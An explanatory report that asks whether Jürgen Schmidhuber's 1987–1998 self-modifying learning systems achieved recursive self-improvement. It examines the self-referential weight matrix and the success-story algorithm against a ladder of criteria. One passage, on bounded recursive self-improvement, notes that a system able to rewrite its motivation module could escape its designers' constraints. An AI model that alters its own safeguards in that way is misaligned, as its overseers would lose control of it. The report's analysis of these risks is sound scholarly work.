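# Whether 1990s self-modifying learners demonstrated recursive self-improvement

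## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and the systems in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system changes itself in ways that make it better at making further useful changes. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could in turn build a better one. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" but offered no program that might produce it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the modern definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Under that definition, self-improvement is recursive when it expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than only raising its performance at a task.

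Between 1987 and 1998 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, first alone and later with colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, designed learning programs that could change the rules by which they learned. He has since presented them as the start of the field of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In his slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms* (2017), he listed his "concrete algorithms for RSI: 1987, 93, 94, 2003" and called his diploma thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". According to a speaker biography from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, his group established the field.

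Others who know this work do not think it achieved recursive self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cited the programs of the 1990s but still described recursive self-improvement as "a purely theoretical concept with no working RSI software known to exist". *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), a *Der Spiegel* article, reported that AI could optimise small parts of its own software but that no AI could make a complete, improved copy of itself.

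These statements could all be true, because a design is not yet a working system and most definitions don't require a complete improved copy. The open question is what the programs of 1987 to 1998 demonstrably did. Whether Schmidhuber did it first is a separate question, because being first doesn't establish how much a program demonstrated.

### Learning, reward and policy

Suppose a courier starts work in a town she does not know. The parcels she delivers are her reward, the measure of how well she is doing. Her policy is the set of habits that determine what she does next, such as which street she tries when two look equally good. Learning is a change of policy through experience. On her first morning, before she has any experience of the town, she tries the wide roads before the alleys. This is an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions before seeing the evidence. After a month,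 she finds that sketching a map at the end of each round lets her master a new district in two days instead of five. She has improved the way she learns, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. If keeping maps then leads her to a better method of mapping, the improvement has become recursive.

The programs of the 1990s use the same notions in numerical form. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, write R(t) for all the reward a learner has collected from the start of its life until time t. If its life ends at time T, the learner at time t tries to make its future average reward,

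(R(T) − R(t)) / (T − t),

exceed its current average. The policy is typically a table of probabilities for the next action. Every change to the table counts as a shift of inductive bias, because it makes some future behaviour likelier, and the behaviour in question may include further changes to the table. The clock never restarts between tasks, and it keeps running while the learner learns.

This last point matters for the courier too. Suppose she delivers 6 parcels an hour for 100 hours, spends 10 hours on a map and delivers nothing, and then delivers 8 an hour for 90 hours. Since she began the map she has delivered 720 parcels in 100 hours, or 7.2 an hour, so the map was worth the time it took. But we can't tell from this rate why she improved. The map may only have shown her shorter routes, or it may also have made her quicker at learning the next district. Only a gain in how well she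 learns would bear on recursion, and much of the argument over the 1990s programs is about how to distinguish the two.

### The systems

The record runs as follows.

- **1987.** In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Schmidhuber proposed that a system should apply its learning strategies to themselves, for instance by letting an evolutionary search over programs evolve better ways of evolving programs.
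- **1992–93.** A technical report of November 1992 and several papers of 1993 described a self-referential network, which is a neural network that can read and change all of its own weights (the connection strengths that determine its behaviour), including those that control the changing.
- **1994.** Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, introduced incremental self-improvement, in which a self-modifying policy (one that includes the instructions for changing it) generates its own changes and a fixed procedure undoes those that do not pay.
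- **1996–98.** Schmidhuber, Zhao, Wiering and others developed the undo procedure into the success-story algorithm, which keeps a change only while average reward since that change exceeds the average since the one before, and they tried it both on self-modifying policies and on adaptive Levin search, a search through short programs that learns by a fixed rule.

Schmidhuber's own list also includes the Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It falls outside the period this report covers.

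The claims for these systems vary widely in strength. The label "first concrete RSI" came thirty years after the thesis. In the thesis abstract, Schmidhuber conceded that his results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference" and that the machines of the day were clearly too weak for it. In *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (1993), he claimed the first neural network with "explicit potential control over all adaptive parameters governing its behavior", and described the paper as a thought experiment. The 1994 report was more ambitious, describing incremental self-improvement as encouraging a system to "improve the way it improves the way it learns".

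Schmidhuber (2020) made the boldest claim in retrospect, writing in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that the success-story algorithm "forces SMPs to come up with better and better self-modification algorithms", where SMPs are self-modifying policies. This is a much stronger claim than that reward rose, because it means the programs kept getting better at changing themselves.

### A ladder of five claims

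The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers several claims of very different strength. It helps to arrange them as a ladder.

1. *The system can modify itself.* Its actions can alter the parts that determine its later actions. A reader can check this from the design alone.
2. *Its modifications raise performance.* The system earns more reward, or makes fewer errors, because of the changes it made.
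3. *Some modifications make later modifications better.* After an early change, the system finds useful further changes more often, sooner or at lower cost than it would have done otherwise.
4. *Such gains compound.* Each gain in the ability to improve leads to another, and the gains grow over some stretch of time instead of petering out.
5. *This happens without human steering.* Nobody picks the changes, judges them or redirects the system along the way.

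The rungs are ordered by ambition, and a system can satisfy a later one without satisfying all the earlier ones. A game-playing program that learns overnight by a fixed rule improves with nobody steering it, so it satisfies rungs 2 and 5 but not 3 and 4. Applying a program to itself also doesn't guarantee that its improvements will compound. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then runs on its own source code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, then stop changing after a few more passes.

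Evidence most often fails to cover the step from rung 2 to rung 3. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it, and they call the procedure that proposes changes the "improver". Given enough time, an ordinary improver can produce a better final system. To show that the improver itself got better, they ask for a swap test, which starts the earlier and later improvers from the same system with the same budget and compares the successors they produce. For the courier, this would mean giving her January self and her June self the same unfamiliar district and equal hours to learn it.

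A weaker test compares a run in which the system can change its method of self-modification with one in which that method is fixed. This fixed-modifier control shows whether being able to change the method helped over the whole run. It does not show whether the later method would beat the earlier one from the same starting point, because the rest of the system has also changed by then.

Few researchers meet the stricter standard even now. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with the same budget. A 1997 paper that lacks a swap test is therefore not unusual, but any claim in it that depends on the test remains unproven.

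### Where the definitions draw the line

Almost everyone agrees that a system needs more than the ability to modify itself to count as recursively self-improving. Yampolskiy puts self-modification at the lowest of three levels; computer viruses that rewrite their code to escape detection are an example. The second level, "weak" self-improvement, tunes software without making its basic algorithm more capable. The third is recursive or "strong" self-improvement, in which a system "gets better at getting better". For this level, he requires that new versions be better than the original at optimising future versions, that the improvements become more substantial over time, and that the system have the potential to replace its original algorithm entirely, more than once. Inventing a faster type of memory would count, but buying more memory would not.

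Yampolskiy applies his scale unevenly to Schmidhuber's work. He classifies meta-learning and learning to learn as weak improvement, but later in the same article he lists the incremental self-improvers among approaches to strong improvement. He also groups them with methods that search through all possible programs for one that provably brings an improvement. That description fits the Gödel machine fairly well but not the 1994 system, which evaluates its changes by the reward that follows, without proving that they are improvements.

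Schmidhuber's own definitions have changed over the years. A note in the 1997 article reserves "learning to learn" for learners that can evaluate and compare learning methods, measure how early learning benefits later learning, and use those measurements to keep useful strategies and discard others. This excludes improvement by luck, as well as any learner that gets steadily faster at learning without measuring how its early learning affects its later learning. The definition concerns a learner's mechanisms and sets no minimum for how much it must improve.

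The measure itself is open to question. The article uses the reward per unit of time since each change, on the grounds that this includes everything collected after later changes that the earlier one may have helped make possible. It does include that reward, but it also includes the direct benefit of the earlier change, just as the courier's 7.2 parcels an hour included the benefit of her shorter routes. A high value is therefore consistent with rung 3 but doesn't establish it.

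By 2020 the emphasis had shifted from measurement to expressive power. Schmidhuber's later account of "true metalearning" starts from a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, with instructions that let the code change itself "in arbitrary computable fashion". A surrounding framework ensures that only useful changes survive. This account excludes transfer learning, where a network trained on one set of images learns another set faster, and the mere tuning of settings such as mutation rates. It would also exclude adaptive Levin search, whose learning rule cannot be rewritten, although that system arguably satisfies the 1997 note when it runs inside the success-story algorithm, which checks its changes against later reward.

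A survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote in July 2026 casts the net wider again. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, define self-improvement for agents built on large pretrained models. In slightly shortened notation,

A(t+1) = U( A(1), …, A(t), E ).

Here A(t) is the agent's configuration at step t, which comprises the model's parameters, prompts, memory, tools and control code. E is a signal the agent produces by running its own policy on a task, and U is the rule that turns this signal, given the earlier configurations, into a lasting change. The equation doesn't require the new configuration to be better, though the survey's prose makes clear that gains are intended. U may also be an ordinary training procedure outside the agent, so an agent qualifies even if its behaviour only supplies the training data. Ren and colleagues separately describe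 the properly self-referential case, in which an agent improves a skill that edits the agent. They call the 1994 system an early recursive self-improving agent, a description that requires more than their general definition does.

Another survey from the same month, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), draws the line at the evaluator, the mechanism that determines what counts as better. Chen, Wang and Qu mapped 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them studied "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, as they define it, also changes "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself" and has no fixed external anchor. The 1994 system fits neither description well. It changes the machinery of improvement, because its policy contains the instructions that generate later changes. But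 it still has a fixed anchor, because reward comes from the environment and the 1994 report specifies a top level that the learner cannot modify.

Schmidhuber had already defended such an anchor in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993), arguing that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", because some rule must always favour the algorithms that lead to good evaluations. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, presented this limit as an advantage in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). Their architecture reprograms itself as it works but is not allowed to rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since a system free to do so could escape its designers' constraints. Their title combines "bounded" and "recursive", which Chen, Wang and Qu treat as opposites. If anything, a fixed evaluator makes it easier to judge whether later changes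 were better than earlier ones, because the comparison has no clear meaning without a constant standard.

The remaining disagreement is about how much humans can be involved. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement "direct" when the system makes every modification itself and "indirect" when, for example, a human scientist and a program work together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop across a whole research operation, where it can be largely closed while humans still play a substantial part. The 1997 article is stricter about earlier systems. Douglas Lenat's programs of the 1970s and 1980s revised their own rules of thumb, but the article sets them aside, partly because a person occasionally had to say which concepts were interesting. No one judged the 1990s learners' changes in this way, but their designers did choose the instructions and the order of the tasks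 in advance. Whether that amounts to steering depends on how much those choices revealed about the solutions.

Set against the ladder, the definitions compare like this:

| Definition | Rungs it requires |
|---|---|
| "Learning to learn" (Schmidhuber and colleagues, 1997) | 1, with a procedure meant to detect 3; no minimum gain |
| "True metalearning" (Schmidhuber, 2020) | 1 in its most general form, with a filter for useful changes |
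| Self-improvement (Ren and colleagues) | 1 in a loose sense, with 2 as the aim |
| Bounded recursive self-improvement (Nivel and colleagues) | 1 except for protected parts, 2, and 5 within set limits |
| Improver gain (Chen, Zhu and Zheng) | 3, shown by a swap test |
| Open-ended recursive self-improvement (Chen, Wang and Qu) | 1 extended to the evaluator, and 5 |
| Recursive self-improvement (Yampolskiy) | 1 to 4, and 5 for the "direct" kind |

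The choice of threshold can decide the dispute before anyone looks at an experiment. If rung 1 is enough, the 1993 and 1994 designs qualify even without experimental results. If rung 4 is the minimum, a program that improved its own learning twice and then stopped would not qualify. Rung 3 is the lowest rung at which "recursive" adds anything to "learning", and a 1990s experiment could in principle have supported or refuted a claim that a system had reached it.

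## Evidence from design: the proposals of 1987 and 1993

Nearly all the evidence we have about the proposals of 1987 and 1993 is their designs. A design is enough to settle rung 1 of the ladder, and if it is complete, we can also work out how much computation each step will take. But we can't tell from a design how often the program will find a useful change, and rungs 2 to 4 all depend on that.

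### Programs that evolve programs

In 1986 Schmidhuber and two collaborators used a genetic algorithm to evolve small programs for simple tasks. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidates, discards the weaker ones and makes new ones from the rest by mutation (changing a piece at random) and crossover (splicing two candidates together). Schmidhuber later recalled that he soon wanted something better than these trivial operations. In his diploma thesis of May 1987, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, he proposed evolving better ones, an approach he called meta-evolution. A second pool would contain programs that alter the programs in the first pool, and each would be rewarded according to how well the altered programs did. A third pool would alter the second, and so on without limit.

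Scoring candidates at the higher levels would take many more trials. If we must test 100 altered programs to score the program that altered them, one candidate takes 100 trials in the second pool, 10,000 in the third, and a million in the fourth.

Schmidhuber also came to find the separate levels unnatural, and another proposal in the thesis collapsed them into one by using a self-referential language, in which the same code can both solve tasks and alter code, including itself. This removes the hierarchy, but useful alterations have no dependable advantage over useless ones unless the system can work out which earlier steps deserve credit for a later reward. This problem, called credit assignment, is hard. If a program alters itself at steps 10 and 500 and earns more reward from step 900 onwards, either alteration may be the cause, or the first may have helped only by leading to the second.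 In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber conceded that the thesis had offered no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system.

Schmidhuber built a simple language of this kind and put it under pressure to organise itself, but he conceded that the few results did not show self-reference. He offered *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* more as inspiration than as practical guidance. He later called the thesis the "first concrete design". It was a design, but "concrete" is harder to defend for the self-referential variant, which lacked the part that would have distinguished good changes from bad.

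### A network that can address its own weights

The 1992–93 network does assign credit, using gradient descent. This standard method of training neural networks moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

At each time step, every unit in the network except the inputs adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a number computed from the sum. This number is the unit's activation. The connections also run in loops, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs, and a network of this type is called recurrent. In an ordinary recurrent network only the training procedure changes the weights. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, a paper for a 1993 conference in Amsterdam, added four features that let the network change them as well:

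1. *Evaluation units* are extra inputs. Each carries the error of one output at the previous step, which is the target value minus the value the network produced.
2. Every connection has an *address*, a string of binary digits.
3. *Analysing units* spell out an address with their activations. One step later, another extra input carries the current weight of the connection at that address.
4. *Modifying units* spell out an address in the same way, and one further unit, called Δ, sets how much the weight at that address will change.

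With binary addresses, a network of n connections needs only about log₂ n extra units for reading and the same number for writing. A separate analysing unit for each connection would never work, because every new unit adds connections, so there would always be more connections than units.

The rule for changing a weight is

w_ij(t+1) = w_ij(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w_ij) − mod(t)‖²).

Here w_ij(t) is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i at time t, adr(w_ij) is its address, and mod(t) is the list of activations of the modifying units. The double bars denote the distance between adr(w_ij) and mod(t). The function g turns the squared distance into a number between 0 and 1, with a narrow peak at zero, so a weight changes substantially only if mod(t) is close to its address.

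Take four connections with the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11, and suppose that Δ is 0.3. If the modifying units stand at exactly (1, 0), and g is 1 at distance zero and 0 elsewhere, the connection at address 10 goes from 0.8 to 1.1 and the other three stay as they were. Gradient descent needs a smoother g than that, such as g(x) = e^(−5x), and in practice activations rarely land exactly on 0 or 1. With the modifying units at (0.9, 0.1), the update comes out like this:

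| Address | Old weight | Squared distance | g | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.017 | 0.505 |
| 01 | −0.200 | 1.62 | 0.0003 | −0.200 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.02 | 0.905 | 1.071 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.82 | 0.017 | 0.105 |

Nearly all of the change goes to the intended connection, and a little leaks to its neighbours.

The update is self-referential when the connection it changes also helps to change connections. Suppose that connection 10 is the only one leading to the Δ unit, and that this unit passes on whatever it receives. A signal of 0.375 through a weight of 0.8 produced the Δ of 0.3. After the exact update, the weight is 1.1, and the same signal produces a Δ of about 0.41. The network has made a second-order change, a self-modification that alters how it generates later ones. The rule makes such changes possible but doesn't ensure that they help, since larger steps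 may be worse than smaller ones.

A complete network must have more than four connections, because the address units need connections of their own. By the paper's unit counts, a network with one ordinary input, one ordinary output and no spare units has 460 connections, and 18 of its 23 units encode addresses.

So the design reaches rung 1, and does so unusually thoroughly. Earlier systems, including one of Schmidhuber's own, had used one network to change the weights of another. He declined to call them self-referential because some of their weights could change only through ordinary gradient descent.

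### Did anyone run it?

The Amsterdam paper contains no experiment. Schmidhuber described it as a thought experiment and said its purpose was to show "that such algorithms are possible at all". He published two other versions in 1993, for conferences in Brighton and San Francisco, with essentially the same equations. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (Schmidhuber, 1993), the Brighton version, leaves experimental evaluations "for the future", and the San Francisco version also ends by leaving them for later. Both cite his technical report of November 1992, but only for a variant trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from reward instead of target values, and they mention no result from it.

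Schmidhuber's later writing is consistent with this. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (2020), he wrote that the self-modifying policies of the later 1990s had worked well in challenging experiments, but he described only the mechanism of the network. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, introduced a scalable successor and noted that there had been "few if any practical studies" of such networks since the 1990s.

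A different account appears in cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, an undated web page with code, which credits the Amsterdam paper with "a small toy sequence-learning experiment". The paper's text contains no such experiment, and the page warns that the original was only partly retrievable. The page's own experiment is new and uses a redesigned network with a fixed set of slow weights and a separate set of changeable ones. The page's creators did not try the version closest to the 1993 design, which has a single set of weights, and expected it to be much harder to train.

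### Expressing a learning rule and finding one

Schmidhuber qualifies his strongest claims about the network with the words "in principle". Within the limits of its size and running time, the network can in principle compute any function that turns its current weights and errors into weight changes. It could therefore run any learning algorithm that fits within those limits, and change the way it changes itself.

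The fullest argument for this is in the San Francisco paper. A conventional computer repeatedly applies simple logical functions, which a recurrent network with suitable weights can imitate. With enough spare units and enough time steps between inputs, such a network can therefore do whatever a given program does on a computer with limited memory and time. Schmidhuber provides this time by holding each input for a fixed number of steps. If the program is a learning algorithm, its inputs include errors and weights, and its outputs are addresses and weight changes.

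This argument is sound as a claim about what the network can express. It shows that for any learning algorithm of suitable size, some setting of the weights would make a large enough network carry it out. But the same is true of every useless algorithm of that size, and the argument doesn't show how to get from random starting weights to a good setting. Schmidhuber recognized this limit. He wrote that the networks had a mechanism for changing their own weights but "must still learn to use this mechanism", and that only experiments could show how practical that was. A network starts with no information about which activations address which weights, so it must learn this first.

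He also limited what he meant by "in principle." He noted that a single unit with unlimited numerical precision could, in theory, encode simultaneous changes to every weight in the network, but set this possibility aside because no practical application has unlimited precision.

The argument is also limited in a way that matters for recursion, because it starts from a network whose weights stay constant while it computes. By the same argument, an ordinary recurrent network that receives its own errors as inputs could run a learning algorithm and store what it learned in its activations, without changing any weight. Schmidhuber reports that in 2001 his former student Sepp Hochreiter trained recurrent networks to learn new functions quickly this way, including all quadratic functions of two variables. So even if someone had run the 1993 network and seen its errors fall faster on each new task,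 that would not have shown that its weight changes were responsible. Showing that would have required a fixed-modifier control, for instance a second network of the same design with Δ held at zero.

### What trains the network

The search for good weights falls to gradient descent, and the network can't alter that procedure. Training runs in sequences. During a sequence the network may rewrite its own weights as often as it likes. At the end, the training procedure adds up the squared errors over the whole sequence and adjusts the weights with which the network *began*:

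w_ab(1) ← w_ab(1) − η · ∂E_total/∂w_ab(1).

E_total is half the sum of the squared errors, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. The fraction measures how E_total would change if the starting weight w_ab(1) were slightly larger. The calculation includes the effects of the network's own weight changes, so gradient descent favors starting weights that lead to helpful self-modification. In this sense it searches for learning algorithms, which makes the design a proposal for meta-learning.

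At the end of each sequence, the weights that Schmidhuber's network has given itself are, in his words, "essentially thrown away". A separate learning algorithm then uses the network's performance to set the initial weights for the next sequence. The network may get better at learning within a sequence, and it may start the next one with better weights, but the changes it made itself never carry over.

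Schmidhuber claimed that the network has potential control over all its parameters. This is true of the weights during a sequence, but only gradient descent changes the starting weights, and he had denied the label "self-referential" to the earlier systems for the same reason. He acknowledged the gap in a footnote and suggested testing the final weights against the best set found so far and keeping them if they do better. This would let the network change its starting weights too. He did not develop the idea further in the 1993 papers.

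It also limits how far improvements could compound. Within one sequence, which may consist of many tasks joined together, an early self-modification could in principle make later ones better. Across sequences, only gradient descent improves the network, and that procedure stays the same throughout training. The network therefore fits poorly with Schmidhuber's later account of true metalearning, in which only useful self-modifications survive, because none of the network's self-modifications survives directly. In that account, his examples of recursive self-improvement are the self-modifying policies and the Gödel machine. He discusses the network under a separate heading, although his 2017 list had included it.

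Some fixed rule at the top is unavoidable, as Schmidhuber argued at the time, so its presence alone is a weak objection. The problem is that the system depends so heavily on this particular rule. Kirsch and Schmidhuber were still concerned about dependence on a hand-designed outer procedure in *Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), where they looked for ways to do without explicit optimisation at that level.

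### Cost and local minima

Gradient descent also takes a lot of computation and memory here. To calculate how a starting weight affects the final error, the training procedure must track how every current weight depends on every starting weight. For n connections, this means storing n² numbers and updating all of them at each time step. Each update involves all the digits of an address, about log₂ n of them, so the computation per step grows in proportion to n² log n.

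Ignoring constant factors, a network with 100 connections would take about 66,000 operations per step, and one with 10,000 connections about 1.3 billion, or 20,000 times as many. In the introductions to the Amsterdam and Brighton papers, Schmidhuber gave the number of operations as n log n, which would be only about 130,000 for the larger network. The derivations in both papers lead to n² log n, and the introduction to the San Francisco paper also gives the higher figure. Self-reference accounts for only part of this computation, since the standard exact method for training ordinary recurrent networks already took on the order of n² operations per step.

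Schmidhuber expected local minima to be a more serious obstacle. These are settings where gradient descent gets stuck because every small change increases the error, although a better setting exists elsewhere. In all three papers he warned of many local minima, because the error depends on the starting weights in an unusually complicated way.

The addressing scheme suggests one reason for this. Suppose the modifying units in the four-connection example have the values (0.9, 0.1), but the network would do better if it changed connection 01. That connection receives only 0.0003 of the change, so the error barely reflects the effect of changing it, and gradient descent has almost no signal for moving the address there. A wider peak would strengthen the signal but make the network's edits less precise, because every change would also affect other weights. Schmidhuber mentioned a variant that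 manipulates weights differently, which he expected to suffer less from local minima and take less computation to train.

By January 1995, when he revised the report on incremental self-improvement, Schmidhuber had given up on gradient descent as the top-level method for evaluating self-modifications. He called it "unsatisfactory" because of local minima and because it needs training sequences that can be repeated exactly, whereas a learner with a single life cannot rerun its past with slightly different starting weights. The method also could not, in general, take into account the learner's entire history, including the time spent on learning. He kept the idea of a learner that changes its own rules for changing itself, but replaced gradient descent with the procedure that undoes changes that have not proved beneficial.

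## Evidence from proof: what the success-story algorithm guarantees

The success-story algorithm (SSA), as it was later named, replaced gradient descent. It is much simpler, works with almost any learning method, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Schmidhuber later claimed that SSA forces a learner to find better and better ways of modifying itself. If the guarantee supported that claim, it would be strong evidence of recursive self-improvement.

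### How the algorithm works

The learner has a single life in which neither the clock nor the total reward R(t) restarts, so its only observation about each change is the reward per unit of time since that change. This includes time spent undoing changes.

To be able to undo changes to its policy, the learner keeps a stack, a pile of records from which it can take only the top one. Before it changes part of its policy, it copies the old part onto the stack. Now and then it calls SSA, and each call ends by adding a tag (t, R(t)) to the stack, which records the time and the total reward so far. Copies saved after a call lie above that call's tag.

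A call at time t has these steps:

1. If the stack contains no tag, add (t, R(t)) and stop.
2. Otherwise, find the top tag (t′, R(t′)) and the next tag down, (t″, R(t″)). If there is only one tag, use the learner's birth, (0, 0), in place of the lower one.
3. Compare the average reward since the top tag, (R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′), with the average since the lower one, (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″).
4. If the average since the top tag is higher, add (t, R(t)) and stop.
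5. If it is equal or lower, use the copies above the top tag to restore the old policy, remove that tag, and return to step 1.

Suppose a learner calls SSA at times 400 and 800, with total rewards of 20 and 70, and changes its policy shortly after each call. At time 1000 its total is 100 and it calls SSA again. Its average reward per time step is 0.150 since the tag (800, 70) and 0.133 since (400, 20), so both changes stay, and the call adds the tag (1000, 100). The learner makes no further changes, and by the next call, at time 1400, its total has risen only to 130.

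| Average reward since | At t = 1000, R = 100 | At t = 1400, R = 130 |
|---|---|---|
| birth (0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| tag (400, 20) | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| tag (800, 70) | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| tag (1000, 100) | – | 0.075 |

This time SSA removes the top tag, because 0.075 is less than 0.100. No saved copies lie above it, so the policy stays the same. SSA then undoes the change that followed the call at 800, because 0.100 is less than 0.110. It keeps the change that followed the call at 400, because 0.110 is more than 0.093, and ends the current call by adding the tag (1400, 130).

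Let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the times of the tags that survive a call, from oldest to newest, leaving out the one the call has just added. The success-story criterion is the chain

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is easy to show that this holds after every call, and refer to earlier reports for the proof. A little algebra shows why SSA needs to compare only two tags at a time. The average since the lower tag is a weighted mean of the average between the two tags and the average since the top tag. The top tag therefore passes exactly when the average since it is higher than the average between the tags, which no longer changes. In the example, the average since the tag at 800 must exceed 0.125, the average between 400 and 800. It did at time 1000 but not at time 1400.

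Every tag passes a test of this kind before another goes on top of it, so the average rises from each interval between surviving tags to the next. At time 1000, the successive averages were 0.050, 0.125 and 0.150. The whole chain follows because leaving out the oldest period, which has the lowest average, raises the average of the rest, and each repetition raises it again.

This also means we could use only the reward log and the times of the calls to work out which changes survived, without knowing what any change did.

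### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees that reward has come in faster, on average, since each surviving tag than since any earlier surviving tag or since birth. It holds in every environment, which is unusual. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, has proofs of convergence, but they assume unlimited experience and usually also that the learner's current input contains everything relevant to its next decision. SSA needs neither assumption because its guarantee covers only rewards the learner has already received. The guarantee therefore doesn't predict anything, as Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge. Until the next call, SSA relies on the assumption that changes which have survived so far will remain useful.

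They also say that SSA can't ensure that reward keeps rising from one fixed interval to the next, or that the learner will find the best policy. They can't predict how fast it will improve either, since that depends on the environment and on the primitives (the basic instructions the designers supply). In the worked example, reward fell from 0.150 per step between times 800 and 1000 to 0.075 per step afterwards. The criterion still held at the end of both calls, because SSA removes any change that would violate it, even if that leaves no changes in the success story.

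A learner that never changes its policy also satisfies the criterion. Schmidhuber and colleagues call this the trivial case. They avoid it by assuming that the learner's instructions allow some changes that bring lasting gains, and by holding every instruction's probability above a small minimum so that the learner keeps trying. Under these conditions, they write, the learner "cannot help getting better". But the conditions only make an improvement possible at some point. They don't limit how long it will take, so it may not happen within a life of length T.

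The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the learner has become better at learning. SSA gives the same guarantee when used with adaptive Levin search, whose rule for learning from successes is fixed. It would also give the same guarantee for changes made at random. Since a learner that cannot improve how it learns can satisfy the criterion, satisfying it doesn't show that a learner has reached rung 3 of the ladder.

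Rung 3 calls for something like the swap test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets the same standard of comparing procedures from a common starting learner with matched resources. SSA can't make this comparison because the two periods it compares start at different times, with different policies, and the longer one contains the shorter. It keeps only a single history of self-modifications, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*.

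Descriptions of SSA often go beyond what the theorem guarantees. Ren and colleagues credit this line of work with the ability to "enforce long-term reward accelerations". Schmidhuber (2003) had already made the claim about better and better self-modifications in *Gödel Machines*, but he conceded in the same passage that SSA measures usefulness only empirically. SSA enforces only a property of the record, by undoing changes that violate it.

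### When reward rises by itself

A simple counterexample, which does not come from these papers, shows how little the criterion reveals about causes. Suppose that reward grows as R(t) = kt², where k is a positive constant, for reasons that have nothing to do with the learner. The average since a tag at time t_i is then

(kt² − kt_i²) / (t − t_i) = k(t + t_i).

The average since a tag is larger for later tags, and the average since birth, kt, is smaller than any of them. The criterion therefore holds for every possible set of tags, so SSA never undoes a change, even one that did nothing. In a fast-growing town, each of the courier's new habits would seem to have made her quicker simply because there were more parcels to deliver.

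With k = 0.0001 and the same tag times, the total reward is 16 at time 400, 64 at time 800, and 100 at time 1000. At time 1000, the average reward is 0.100 since birth, 0.140 since the first tag, and 0.180 since the second, so both changes stay.

Even a harmful change can pass the test. Suppose the change made just after time 800 reduces the learner's reward by 0.05 per step. Its total at time 1000 is then 90 instead of 100. The average since 800 is 0.130 and the average since 400 is 0.123, so the change stays, even though the learner has earned over a quarter less reward since 800 than it would have without it.

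SSA does not favour changes in general. If reward arrives at a constant rate, all the averages are equal and SSA undoes every change, because a tie counts as a failure. If reward keeps falling for outside reasons, SSA undoes good changes along with bad ones. Schmidhuber and colleagues call such environments "unfriendly" and note that only the trivial kind of success is possible there.

The rise in reward may also come from the learner's own later changes. Suppose that a change made at time 400 does nothing but survives the next call by luck. Total reward is 18 at time 400 and 40 at time 800, so the average per step rises slightly, from 0.045 before the change to 0.055 after it. The learner then makes a useful change that yields 0.20 per step. At time 1000 the total is 80, and the averages are 0.080 since birth, 0.103 since time 400 and 0.200 since time 800. The useless change survives as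 long as the average since time 400 stays above 0.045, which it will while the later change keeps yielding high reward.

An earlier change that helped make later gains possible could be an instance of recursive improvement. The drawback of crediting it with those gains is that the reward averages would be the same if it had contributed nothing.

### Schmidhuber's replies

Schmidhuber anticipated much of this in the January 1995 revision of his report. In one comment, he conceded that the system "will never have a proof" that a particular change was the true reason for more reward. The system has to generalise from single experiences, and what looks useful may be a fluke. When its reward changes, it also can't tell whether the task has changed or its own earlier actions are having a delayed effect. Schmidhuber considered this a weakness of all inference from a single life. In a footnote, he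 wrote that you may be punished tomorrow for scratching your ear ten years ago, and would generally have no way of discovering the true reason.

He also argued that changes that are "useful just by chance" need not be a disaster, because a useless or harmful change typically looks useful only when later, truly useful changes have more than made up for it. The learner can also reverse the change through a further self-modification. SSA keeps testing each change for as long as it stays in force, possibly for the rest of the learner's life.

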